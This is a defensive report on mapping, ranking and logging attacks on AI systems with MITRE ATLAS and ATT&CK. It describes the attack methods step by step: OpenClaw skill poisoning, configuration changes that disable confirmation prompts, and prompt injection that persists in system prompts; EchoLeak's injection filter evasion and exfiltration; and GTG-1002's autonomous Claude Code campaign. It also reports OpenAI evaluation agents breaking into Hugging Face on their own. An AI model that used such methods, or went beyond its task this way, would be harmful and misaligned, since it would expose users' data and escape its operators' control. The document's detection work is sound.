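MITRE's maturity labels show whether the evidence for a technique comes from research (Feasible), a realistic test (Demonstrated) or a real attack (Realized). They are most useful for deciding what to do next. If a Realized technique applies to the firm's systems, the team can go straight to checking whether its logs would show the attack. A Demonstrated technique is worth trying on the firm's own system first, because it may not work on a different configuration. A Feasible technique can usually wait until its label changes, unless the damage would be severe or preventing it would take little money or effort.

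The team should read the label of the exact sub-technique. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists indirect prompt injection as Demonstrated. Its *Direct* page lists direct injection as Realized, and the site also lists the parent technique, LLM Prompt Injection, as Realized. An analyst who copied the parent's label would overstate the evidence for the indirect form.

A low label can also reflect poor reporting rather than low danger. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* combined 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics from 2022 and 2023. In ATT&CK version 12.1, 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of these sources. Some of the missing techniques may have been rare in those two years. But the number of techniques reported also depended partly on the type of source. Companies that manage security or respond to incidents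 for clients reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated records or public information.

Reporting is probably less complete for attacks on AI than for other attacks, since an investigator can't report a prompt injection if nobody kept the prompt. So although a Realized label is good evidence that attackers use a technique, a Feasible label is much weaker evidence that they don't.

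### The four OpenClaw incidents

MITRE investigated four OpenClaw incidents, dated 25 January to 3 February 2026. Researchers found or demonstrated all of them.

In the first case study (AML.CS0048), a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for connected applications. The researcher could also use the chat window to make the agent run its add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, and this gave the researcher full administrator rights inside the agent's container.

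The second (AML.CS0049) was a supply-chain attack. Researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt that could run any code on the user's machine. They exploited weaknesses in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it got more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.

In the third (AML.CS0050), the victim only had to click a malicious link. The web page then sent a forged request to the OpenClaw gateway on the victim's computer and changed the agent's configuration. An attacker could then turn off the step that asks the user for confirmation, escape the container and run commands on the computer itself. The attack took milliseconds and exploited a flaw listed as CVE-2026-25253.

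For the fourth (AML.CS0051), the security company HiddenLayer put an indirect prompt injection on a web page. The text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model and made the model call a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each task), so the attacker could keep sending commands from a remote server.

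MITRE mapped these incidents to ATLAS, graphed the attack paths, and named direct and indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation and modification of the agent's configuration as common techniques. Sundar wrote that the team had deduced "chokepoint techniques" from this work, while the investigation report describes the shared techniques by how often they appeared.

A technique's frequency and importance can differ, even among these four cases. Judging by MITRE's summaries, three of them involved a malicious prompt, if commands typed into an exposed chat window count. The one-click attack did not need one, so even a perfect injection filter would have missed it. That attack was so damaging because it changed the agent's configuration, which removed the safeguards on everything the agent did afterwards. MITRE listed two mitigations for prompt injection but was still investigating what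 to recommend against Modify AI Agent Configuration.

Four incidents in one product can't show which techniques are common across AI agents. The pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for in a popular new program. MITRE also used maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood. That is reasonable when there is no better measure, but it has the reporting problem described above.

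### Why a chokepoint can outrank a more frequent technique

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had already developed a way to score chokepoints in ATT&CK. *Top Attack Technique Methodology* defines a chokepoint as a technique where many others converge or diverge, so that eliminating it would disrupt the attacker. Process Injection (T1055) is a good example because many techniques can lead to it and many can follow it, whereas Defacement (T1491) usually comes at the end of an attack and so makes a poor chokepoint.

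Analysts count the techniques that can come before (*x*_b) and after (*x*_a) the one in question. The score is a weighted sum:

*C* = *w*_b *u*_b(*x*_b) + *w*_a *u*_a(*x*_a)

Each function *u* converts a count to a number that is 0 at or below a lower cut-off, 1 at or above an upper cut-off, and rises in a straight line between them. The weights add up to 1. With equal weights and illustrative cut-offs of 0 and 10, a technique with eight predecessors and six successors scores 0.7, while one with a single predecessor and no successors scores 0.05.

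Suppose an agent faces 100 attempted attacks. Sixty hide their instructions in web pages, and forty use e-mails or uploaded files. Fifty of the 100, spread across all these routes, try to steal data through a tool that sends messages outside the company. Blocking injections from web pages stops sixty attacks at first, but the attackers can move to e-mail. Restricting the sending tool stops only fifty, but those attackers can't get round it by hiding their instructions somewhere else. The less frequent technique is therefore the better one to defend against, provided the agent has no other way to send data out.

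The method depends heavily on judgement. Its creators examined each technique by hand, searched threat reports for what came before and after it, and called the result highly subjective. They separately measured how often attackers use each technique, with data from a limited group of contributors between April 2019 and July 2021, but couldn't tell whether an increase meant more attacks or better detection.

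A third part of their score, "actionability", would distort a ranking of AI techniques because it favours techniques with more public detections and mitigations. Rootkits (T1014) had none in the collections the analysts used, so they scored badly. New AI techniques would also score badly, because fewer people have written defences for them. For example, MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect* entry, on indirect prompt injection, does not yet link the technique to any artifacts, the files and other digital objects that D3FEND uses to connect attacks to defences. A team should instead ask what it could do about the technique on its own system, such as making an agent's configuration file read-only.

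### A worked ranking

The following example is invented. A company has three AI systems, and the inventory fields for them are as follows.

| Field | Support chatbot | Coding agent | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Rented model | Rented model, with add-ons from a public registry | Built in-house |
| Training | None by the firm | None by the firm | Monthly, on payments and customers' disputes |
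| Untrusted input | Customers' messages, and documents that include moderated forum posts | Public bug reports and web pages | Payments |
| Tools and credentials | Looks up the customer's own orders | Runs commands, edits code and holds a cloud key | None |
| Memory | None between chats | Notes and settings that the agent can edit | None |
| Worst wrong output | Sends customers to a fraudulent payment page | Leaks the key or adds malicious code to a product | Approves a whole pattern of fraud |

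The team considers six techniques, which makes 18 combinations of system and technique. It excludes attacks by insiders, so direct injection doesn't apply to the coding agent, which takes instructions only from staff. In total, the team rules out eleven combinations because the technique doesn't apply to the system, leaving seven.

Exposure is 1 if the attack takes a long effort, 2 if an outsider needs some help or a particular opening, and 3 if any member of the public can try it. Consequence is 1 for a nuisance, 2 for a loss the firm can absorb, and 3 for serious harm. Maturity is 1 for Feasible, 2 for Demonstrated, and 3 for Realized.

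| System | Technique | Exposure | Consequence | Maturity | Product | Product without maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Coding agent | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software, through an add-on | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Fraud classifier | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Coding agent | Modify AI Agent Configuration | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
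| Support chatbot | Direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Fraud classifier | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Support chatbot | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The maturity scores for prompt injection come from PromptRiskDB, and those for the add-on and the configuration come from MITRE's OpenClaw report. The scores of 3 for evasion and poisoning are assumptions based on the attacks on Ant Group and VirusTotal. A real team should take every maturity label from the current ATLAS data file.

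Indirect prompt injection appears twice, with different scores for the coding agent and the chatbot. A stranger can file a bug report that the coding agent will read, and the agent can run commands. To reach the chatbot, an attacker has to get a forum post past a moderator, and the chatbot can do less harm. The team should therefore score each technique separately for each system rather than give it one score for the whole company.

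If maturity is dropped, indirect injection against the coding agent moves from a three-way tie to first place on its own. Modify AI Agent Configuration rises from fourth to a tie for second, and indirect injection against the chatbot from last to fifth, above direct injection and poisoning. These three rows are the ones labelled Demonstrated. If criminals already use these techniques without anyone reporting it, the first ranking placed them too low.

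If the team has time for three techniques, it has to choose two of the three that are tied in the second ranking. The chokepoint argument is a reason to pick Modify AI Agent Configuration, because an injected instruction or a poisoned add-on could lead to it, and the agent may then stop asking for permission. Choosing between the add-on and evasion is harder, and may depend on whether the fraud team can take on evasion.

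### The weakness of multiplying the scores

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 rank the levels, but multiplying them also treats the distances between levels as meaningful. In the table, direct injection against the chatbot scores 9 and indirect injection scores 8. If the team had used 2.5 instead of 2 for every middle level, direct injection would still score 9, but indirect injection would score about 15.6 and rank above it, even though the attacks were the same.

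The products can also hide large differences in cost. Suppose a stolen cloud key would cost the company $2 million and a successful evasion $20,000. The first loss is 100 times the second, but its consequence score is only 1.5 times as high (3 versus 2), and both attacks have a product of 18. Maturity scores have the same problem, since a Feasible technique gets a third of the score of a Realized one and there is no evidence that it is a third as likely. Adding the scores, as Anthropic does in a risk score of its own, does not solve this, because a sum also depends on the distances between scores.

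Some attacks rank above others however the team spaces the levels. For example, a supply-chain attack on the coding agent scores at least as high as poisoning the fraud classifier on all three measures, and higher on exposure. Each of the four lower rows ranks below at least one of the top three for the same reason, so none of them can come first. But Modify AI Agent Configuration could still rank above evasion if a consequence score of 3 is far worse than a 2. The team has to decide whether it is by discussing the actual losses.

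### Setting the cut-off

It is better to decide how many techniques to cover from the time available than from a rule such as "cover everything above 10", which would be arbitrary because the products have no natural scale. If each technique takes about a week and the team has three weeks this quarter, it covers three. A sensible exception is to cover any combination with a 3 for both exposure and consequence, whatever its maturity.

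Techniques below the cut-off should stay on the list with the name of the person who accepted the risk. Some may have a simple fix. For instance, the company could stop the chatbot from retrieving forum posts, which would remove the easiest route for indirect injection without new detection.

The team should score a system again whenever one of its inventory fields changes. If the support chatbot gains a tool that issues refunds without approval, the consequence score for direct injection could rise from 1 to 3. The product of the scores would then rise from 9 to 27, the highest in the table, even though the model and the technique had not changed.

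## Recording an incident in both frameworks

A team can use its own incidents to set priorities only if it records them in a searchable form. This is harder for attacks on AI than for ordinary intrusions, because one incident may involve a poisoned document, an AI agent and a stolen password, and neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK describes all three well.

### A rule for choosing identifiers

The analyst should write down what happened in plain words, one step per line, before looking for identifiers. Four rules then cover most cases:

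1. If the attacker acted on an AI system, or through one, record the ATLAS technique.
2. If the attacker acted in ordinary infrastructure, such as a mail server, a laptop or a user account, record the ATT&CK technique.
3. If a step did both, record both.
4. If the attacker used AI of their own, record that in a separate field.

If no identifier fits a step, the analyst should write "none" rather than pick the nearest one, because someone searching the records later would take a forced match as evidence that the technique was used.

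To decide whether a step belongs in both frameworks, the analyst can imagine an ordinary program in place of the AI system. If ATT&CK's description would still fit, the step needs an ATT&CK identifier too. In one MITRE case study, researchers from the news site Cybernews tested Lenovo's support chatbot in 2025. They used prompt injection to make it write a reply containing hidden code. When a human support agent opened the chat, the code sent the agent's session cookie (the token that keeps a user logged in) to the researchers' server. The prompt injection has an identifier only in ATLAS, but the cookie theft has one in both frameworks (AML.T0113 and T1539) because an ordinary web page could have delivered the same code.

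A fake tool for the e-mail service Postmark is harder to classify. In 2025 an attacker published a package that let AI agents send e-mail through Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released an update that sent them a blind copy of every message. The package's own code did this without deceiving a model, so an analyst could reasonably record only Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) from ATT&CK. MITRE also cites the incident under an ATLAS technique for poisoned agent tools (AML.T0110.001). Recording that technique too is useful because responders have to find every agent that used the package. If a package only carries ordinary malware and doesn't change how the tool works, MITRE suggests treating it as a malicious package instead.

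The fourth rule keeps AI-enabled attacks out of the count of attacks on AI. ATLAS has some entries for attackers' own use of AI, such as Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102). MITRE's example is LAMEHUG, malware from the hacking group APT28 that used a model hosted on Hugging Face to write its commands. If the analyst listed AML.T0102 as a step, readers would think someone had attacked the victim's AI. AML.T0102 therefore belongs in the separate field, while the commands the malware ran get ATT&CK identifiers.

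The field for the attacker's use of AI should give the model or service, the steps it was used for, who made the decisions, and how the team knows this. Most victims will have to write "unknown", because a phishing e-mail leaves much the same records whether a person or a model wrote it.

### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single e-mail could make Copilot send a user's confidential data to an outside server, even if the user never opened the e-mail or clicked on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in turn. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025).

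EchoLeak was a disclosed vulnerability with no known victims. MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited it and classes the case as an exercise. The GCVE vulnerability record (2025) also lists exploitation as "none". The security vendor Aviatrix lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", which contradicts both records.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches the user's mail and documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The attack depended on Copilot retrieving the researchers' e-mail.

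The table's ATLAS column follows MITRE's case study AML.CS0059 in release 2026.07. Vectra AI's *AI agent security* gives the release date as 7 August 2026. At least eleven of the twelve ATLAS techniques have no ATT&CK link, so the ATT&CK column is a judgement based on the rule above. A team should check the ATT&CK identifiers in version 20 before using them.

| Event | ATLAS | ATT&CK | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
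| Researchers write instructions meant to get past Microsoft's injection filter | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | none | Develop Capabilities (T1587) would fit if a prompt counts as a tool |
| They put the instructions in business-like text that Copilot is likely to retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | none | Concerns the same text as the row above |
| They set up a web server to receive the data | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) | Stage Capabilities (T1608) | No AI involved, so the rule alone would give only ATT&CK |
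| They send the e-mail to a user | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) | Copilot is not directly on the internet, though anyone can e-mail its users |
| The wording looks harmless to a human reader | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | none | A property of the e-mail, not a separate action |
| Copilot's retrieval system takes in the e-mail | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | none | Happens automatically, but MITRE counts it as Persistence |
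| The user asks Copilot something, and it retrieves the e-mail and follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (AML.T0051.002) | none | The Indirect form (AML.T0051.001) also fits |
| Copilot gathers confidential data that the user can see | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Nobody took over the user's account |
| Copilot's answer hides where the instructions came from and gets past a link filter | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | none | One entry covers deceiving the user and evading a filter |
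| The user's software loads an image whose address contains the data | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | none | Same transfer of data as the next row |
| The request leaves through a Microsoft Teams address that the security policy allows | AML.T0025, under Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Teams only relays the data to the researchers' server |
| Disclosure harms the company or its staff | External Harms (AML.T0048) | none | Did not happen |

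Someone who saw only the ATT&CK column would think this was an ordinary data theft through a flaw in an online program. They might look for a compromised account, though there wasn't one. The ATLAS column shows how the theft worked. But the network team can use the ATT&CK technique T1567 to find its existing rules for data leaving through web services, and no ATLAS link would lead it to them.

Other analysts have mapped the e-mail differently. servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* also uses T1190, and extends it to the collection and theft of the data. Aviatrix lists "User Execution: Malicious Link", which is wrong because the attack needed no click. Phishing (T1566) doesn't fit either, even though the attack arrived by e-mail, because phishing means deceiving a person and this e-mail only had to manipulate Copilot. Since careful analysts can disagree about a step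 like this, the record should keep the plain description beside the identifiers. A colleague can then correct the mapping without investigating the incident again.

The number of rows doesn't measure how complex the attack was. Three of the twelve rows describe the wording of one e-mail, and two describe one transfer of data. Another analyst could record the same attack in eight rows.

MITRE includes the last row because the attack *could* have caused harm. That is reasonable in a case study, but in a company's own records the row would suggest a loss that never happened. An incident record should also measure harm by the number of people who ran a malicious add-on, rather than the number of downloads. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation reported more than 4,000 downloads of one add-on in an hour, whereas the case study in release 2026.07 reports that 16 users downloaded and ran it in its first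 eight hours.

A script could fill the ATT&CK column from MITRE's own links where they exist, but some are wrong or out of date. In release 2026.07, Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) both link to T1211, which is ATT&CK's identifier for Exploitation for Defense Evasion. Impersonation (AML.T0073) links to T1656, which has probably been replaced, because MITRE moved Impersonation under a new technique, Social Engineering (T1684), in April 2026, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026).

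### SesameOp, which used an AI service without attacking a model

Microsoft reported in November 2025 that SesameOp, the malware mentioned above, received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for developers. The attackers didn't try to change how a model behaved.

Under the rule, SesameOp has a much shorter ATLAS record than EchoLeak. The steps that put the malware on a computer, and the commands it ran, need only ATT&CK identifiers. The command channel needs both Web Service (T1102), because any web service could have carried the messages, and AI Service API (AML.T0096), because this one was an AI service. The ATLAS identifier also reminds the investigator to ask the AI provider for account records. The field for the attacker's own AI should record that the attacker used an AI service as a channel, and that there is no sign that a model chose the commands.

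EchoLeak and SesameOp also need different responses. After a prompt injection like EchoLeak, the team has to find the malicious text, remove it from everything the assistant can retrieve, and limit what the assistant can send out. SesameOp involves no injected text, so the team removes the malware and asks the provider to revoke the API key.

But revoking a key doesn't always work. In February 2026 Check Point Research showed that malware could open the public web pages of Grok and Microsoft Copilot and ask the assistants to fetch an attacker's website. The assistants then passed data to the attacker and commands back to the malware. Nobody had to log in, so there was no key to revoke. MITRE gives this variant its own technique, AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114). An analyst who records it as AML.T0096 would point responders to the wrong remedy.

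### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the largest of these attempts to record attackers' use of AI in ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and mapped them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics.

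That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 techniques. An observation therefore probably means that an account used a technique at least once, so the total is a poor measure of the volume of attacks.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

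The highest-risk actor, GTG-1002, ran an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. It scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (*r* = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores.

The number of ATT&CK techniques an attacker uses is a weak basis for ranking attackers. Using many techniques may once have been a sign of a skilled team, but an attacker with an AI assistant can try a wide range of them without much skill. Technical sophistication was almost as weak a guide (*r* = 0.28).

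### How the risk score works, and its limits

The score adds three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid multiplying the components, as traditional risk formulas do, because a zero in one makes the whole result zero. In one of their examples, a novice accidentally creates a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the novice has no malicious intent, although the exploit is dangerous.

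Suppose that each component runs from 0 to 1 and all three have equal weight. A novice with scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.6 gets 50 out of 100 by addition and 0 by multiplication. A criminal with 0.5 on all three also gets 50 by addition, but 12.5 by multiplication. Addition gives the novice a score above zero, but it is the same score as the criminal's, and the two need very different responses. Guru and colleagues say that their score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed.

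The study has several weaknesses as evidence about attackers in general:

- **Selection.** Anthropic studied only accounts that it had caught and that had left enough detail to map. Skilled attackers who avoid detection, or use other companies' models, aren't in the sample.
- **Scoring.** Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own data. Removing technical sophistication hardly changes the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96), but this only shows that one component matters little. It doesn't show that high scorers do more damage.
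- **Circularity.** The score rewards actors for getting more help from the model. An attacker who lets an AI agent run most of an operation will therefore tend to score highly, which is partly why GTG-1002 stands out.
- **Mapping.** The analysts looked for ATT&CK techniques in each summary. They found that every observation fitted the framework, but behaviour without an identifier would not have become an observation.

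The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

The mapping was also out of date when the study appeared on 3 June. MITRE had split Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in the data (used by 84.4% of accounts), into Stealth and Defense Impairment five weeks earlier. A team that records incidents in version 20 would have to remap the study's figures before comparing them with its own.

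### Whether ATT&CK needs identifiers for autonomous attacks

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK leaves out what made GTG-1002 dangerous. The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected the agent to common hacking tools. The agent carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and theft, and made many of the decisions itself. ATT&CK has identifiers for the individual actions, such as using SSH to reach another machine (T1021.004), but according to the study it has none for an AI that links the stages together, decides where to go next or acts without human approval.

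The opposing view is that ATT&CK should record behaviour, whatever tool performs it. Positive Technologies attributes this approach to MITRE, and adds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the actions involved. The approach is practical because a rule that detects an unexpected SSH connection works whether a person or an agent opened it. Separate identifiers for AI would duplicate techniques without helping the engineer who writes the rule.

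A recent attack in Mexico supports parts of both arguments. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to break into 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Dragos, an industrial security company, found that the AI had identified the utility's industrial network as a target without being asked to look for one. But the AI created no new industrial attack techniques, and the attacker did not get into the control systems, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*. An ATT&CK record could describe every action the attacker took against the utility without showing that the AI had identified the target.

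The missing information matters more after detection than during it. If an agent can move to its next target within seconds, a playbook that allows an hour to isolate a machine will fail. Knowing that an AI ran the attack also changes what an investigator can infer about the people behind it, because a group that uses 30 techniques competently may have had experts or only a good agent.

Anthropic is therefore right that something is missing, but orchestration doesn't seem to belong in a technique, because a technique describes one action and orchestration is how all the actions fit together. If MITRE gave orchestration a technique identifier, analysts would have to attach it to every step or choose one step arbitrarily. Guru and colleagues propose new cross-cutting categories rather than ordinary techniques, which is closer to the separate field in the rule above. For GTG-1002, that field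 could read as follows.

| Part of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and tools | Claude Code, connected to open-source security-testing tools |
| Steps | Reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement, exfiltration |
| Who made the decisions | The attackers built the system; the agent decided much of what to do and which data to collect |
| How this is known | Anthropic's records of the account |

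The last line shows the main weakness of this approach. Anthropic could see the prompts, but GTG-1002's victims could see only the connections to their systems. They might suspect an agent from the speed of the attack, but a fast script can look similar. If MITRE added a new category, most incident reports would leave it blank for the same reason.

ATLAS doesn't fill the gap either. Its Deploy AI Agent technique (AML.T0103) mentions agents that decide for themselves how to reach an attacker's goal, but it covers agents launched inside the victim's environment. GTG-1002 apparently ran its agent on its own machine.

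### The AI techniques in ATT&CK versions 19 and 20

MITRE has added some techniques for attackers' use of AI to ATT&CK itself. Version 19, released in April 2026, included "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software. Judging by their names, these cover individual uses of AI, such as writing a phishing message or asking a chatbot about a target. They would suit many of the accounts in Anthropic's study, but they don't describe an agent that runs an operation.

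MITRE's summary of version 20 (October 2026) doesn't list the new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques or specify whether any covers orchestration, so it doesn't show that MITRE has addressed Anthropic's claim. MITRE probably added few such techniques, because the number of detection strategies roughly matches the number of techniques and rose by only six from the 697 that SCYTHE counted in version 19.

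MITRE publishes a detailed changelog with each release, and a team can check the new entries against GTG-1002. A technique that covers an agent choosing its next target would address part of Anthropic's claim, but one that covers only using AI to make something or get information would not.

The new campaign entry for the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure may be more relevant than the techniques. The breach is probably the attack that Dragos investigated. A campaign entry describes a whole operation, so MITRE can use it to record how much the AI did without creating a technique for that. But a team could search for every autonomous attack only if MITRE recorded this information the same way each time.

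### Incidents without an outside attacker

Both frameworks assume that there is an attacker. All 16 tactic definitions in ATLAS begin with "The adversary is", followed by the adversary's goal. This assumption makes it difficult to record an incident in which a developer's own AI agent goes beyond its task without anyone telling it to.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the incident in August after an independent investigation. OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and criminals hadn't hijacked them.

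ATT&CK still works fairly well for the victim of such an incident. Somebody or something has entered the victim's systems without permission, and the usual techniques for stolen credentials or exploited software describe what happened. The victim's analysts may not know for days that the intruder was another company's test, but they can contain the intrusion without knowing this.

The incident is harder for the developer to record. Its agent was the source of the attack, so the ATLAS techniques for attacks on AI don't apply unless somebody manipulated the agent. "AI-enabled attack" doesn't fit either, because nobody was using the agent to attack. The tactics are also a poor fit, since each one describes an attacker's goal. If an agent copies a password while trying to finish a test, Credential Access describes the action correctly. But that label would imply that somebody wanted to steal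 passwords, when the cause may have been a badly defined task or a gap in the sandbox (an isolated test environment). The ATLAS entry for Deploy AI Agent covers a similar problem, the loss of control that comes with an autonomous agent, but only for the adversary who launched it.

Such incidents could also distort threat intelligence. If analysts recorded OpenAI's agents as an attacker group, other companies might plan their defences against an opponent that has no lasting aims. It's also unclear whether an agent acting on its own counts as the threat actor that MITRE's Realized maturity label requires. The technique worked outside a laboratory, but this doesn't show that criminals have adopted it.

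A team can avoid most of this by recording whether the intent came from an outside attacker, an insider, its own agent without an attacker, or an unknown source. It can still use ATT&CK identifiers to describe what an agent did, but it should leave incidents without an attacker out of its counts of attacker behaviour. For these incidents, the developer should also record the agent's task and permissions, the limit the agent exceeded, and what stopped it. The developer needs these details to prevent a repeat, and neither framework has a place for them. NIST's "control incident" is a suitable label, provided that no prompt injection caused the action.

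The analyst should record attacker involvement as "unknown" until they have checked the agent's inputs. An agent that follows a hidden instruction on a web page can look exactly like one that has exceeded its task on its own. If the team assumes there was no attacker, it may never look for the injected text, and the next agent to read that page could do the same.

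## Collecting logs and writing detections for AI attacks

An investigator can find injected text only if someone logged what the agent read. Most SOCs log processes, logons and network connections, which show what an agent did to other systems but seldom why. Detecting attacks on AI therefore requires some new logging, though not for every ATLAS technique, because ordinary logs already contain part of the evidence.

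### What existing logs show

MITRE's list of data components (kinds of record) for Enterprise ATT&CK version 18 includes none specific to prompts, models or tool calls. The closest is Application Log Content, which is broad enough to cover a log of prompts but doesn't specify what that log should contain. Version 20 has the same number of components, so MITRE has probably not added a more specific one since.

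| Question | What a SOC usually has | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | Network traffic, usually encrypted | The prompt, and any documents or web pages added to it |
| Which model answered? | A connection to the supplier's address | The model, its version and its settings |
| What did the agent do? | A new process, a changed file or a web request | The tool it called, with the arguments |
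| Who was it acting for? | The account it used | The agent's own identity, and the person who gave it the task |
| What might it do differently next time? | Changes to local settings files | Changes to its memory, and where they came from |

Logging only what users type misses attacks in the content an AI system retrieves. In EchoLeak, the attack was in an e-mail that Copilot retrieved while answering a user's harmless question.

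Existing logs hold enough evidence to detect some attacks on AI. In "LLMjacking", a criminal uses stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, has rules for this, and detection.fyi, a catalogue of public detection rules, reproduces them. One raises an alert when a single account calls models on Amazon's Bedrock service from at least three countries and three internet addresses. The rule needs the caller's identity and location, but not the prompts.

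Logs from laptops and servers can also help. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* monitors the settings folders of AI tools, including OpenClaw's. It could catch malware that changes an agent's configuration, but may miss a change made by the agent's own software, such as the one in the one-click OpenClaw attack. Another rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, covers AI tools that open files containing passwords or keys. On Linux, according to detection.fyi, it detects only file creation, so it would miss an agent that reads an SSH key already on the machine.

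Elastic Security Labs claims that its existing rules map to every stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents broke into ordinary infrastructure. But mapping rules to an attack afterwards doesn't show that they would have raised alerts in time, or that an analyst would have noticed the alerts. Records from the victim's servers also couldn't show what task the agents had been given.

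### A minimum log record

Judging from the incidents described above, the following fields should be enough to investigate most attacks on an agent. The examples come from the agent that screens job applications.

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time, session and event number | 02:00:14, session 8841, event 7 | Puts the events in order |
| Person, agent and credential | The recruiter, the screening agent and its mailbox account | Shows who gave the task and whose permissions the agent used |
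| Model, version and settings | The rented model's version, and the version of the agent's standing instructions | Shows whether something changed before the odd behaviour |
| Content and its source | A CV, uploaded by an applicant, marked "untrusted" | Lets the team find the injected text |
| Tool call and result | Send e-mail; the recipient, the attached files, "sent" | Shows what left the company |
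| Memory or configuration change | The old value, the new value and the content that led to it | Lets the team undo the change |
| Safeguard decisions | Injection filter: not flagged; human approval: not required | Shows which defence failed |

The program that passes requests between the model and its tools should write this record. If the model writes it, an attacker can inject an instruction to leave something out.

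Logs of tool calls need to include the arguments, because "the agent sent an e-mail" could describe either its normal work or the theft of applicants' files. If a tool runs commands, the log should also record the machine and process ID, so that an analyst can find the matching process records the SOC already has.

Even a complete record shows only the order of events. If the agent reads a CV at 02:00:10 and emails a stranger four seconds later, the CV may well have contained the instruction, but it could also have come from an older document or the agent's memory, so the analyst still has to read the text.

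### Privacy, retention and suppliers

A full AI log is itself a risk, because prompts can contain medical details, contracts or complaints about a manager, and tool arguments can contain passwords. An organisation can keep this text in a separate store that analysts can open only for an investigation, and send the SOC the other fields with a reference to the text. The logging program should remove passwords and keys before it saves anything.

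Some companies may prefer to keep only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. The team can use it to check whether another agent read the same file. But nobody can recover an unknown instruction from a hash, and changing one character of the text gives a different hash. Hashes are therefore more useful alongside the text than in place of it.

Separate stores also make it easier to set different retention periods. Thirty days for prompt text and one year for the other fields are reasonable starting points, subject to the law and to how long the company's investigations usually take. If a company logs 200,000 prompts a day, each averaging 20 kilobytes of text and one kilobyte of other fields, the text takes up 4 gigabytes a day, or 120 gigabytes for thirty days. The other fields take up about 73 gigabytes for a year.

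Agents with memory need an exception to the thirty-day period. If an agent can keep a note indefinitely, an instruction planted in January may take effect in June. The company should keep the source text of each memory for as long as the memory exists.

Logs can also carry an attack. Some Elastic rules use a language model to assess whether command lines and other alert details are malicious. An attacker can choose some of that text, so a SOC that uses such a tool should treat the log as untrusted content and not let the model close alerts by itself.

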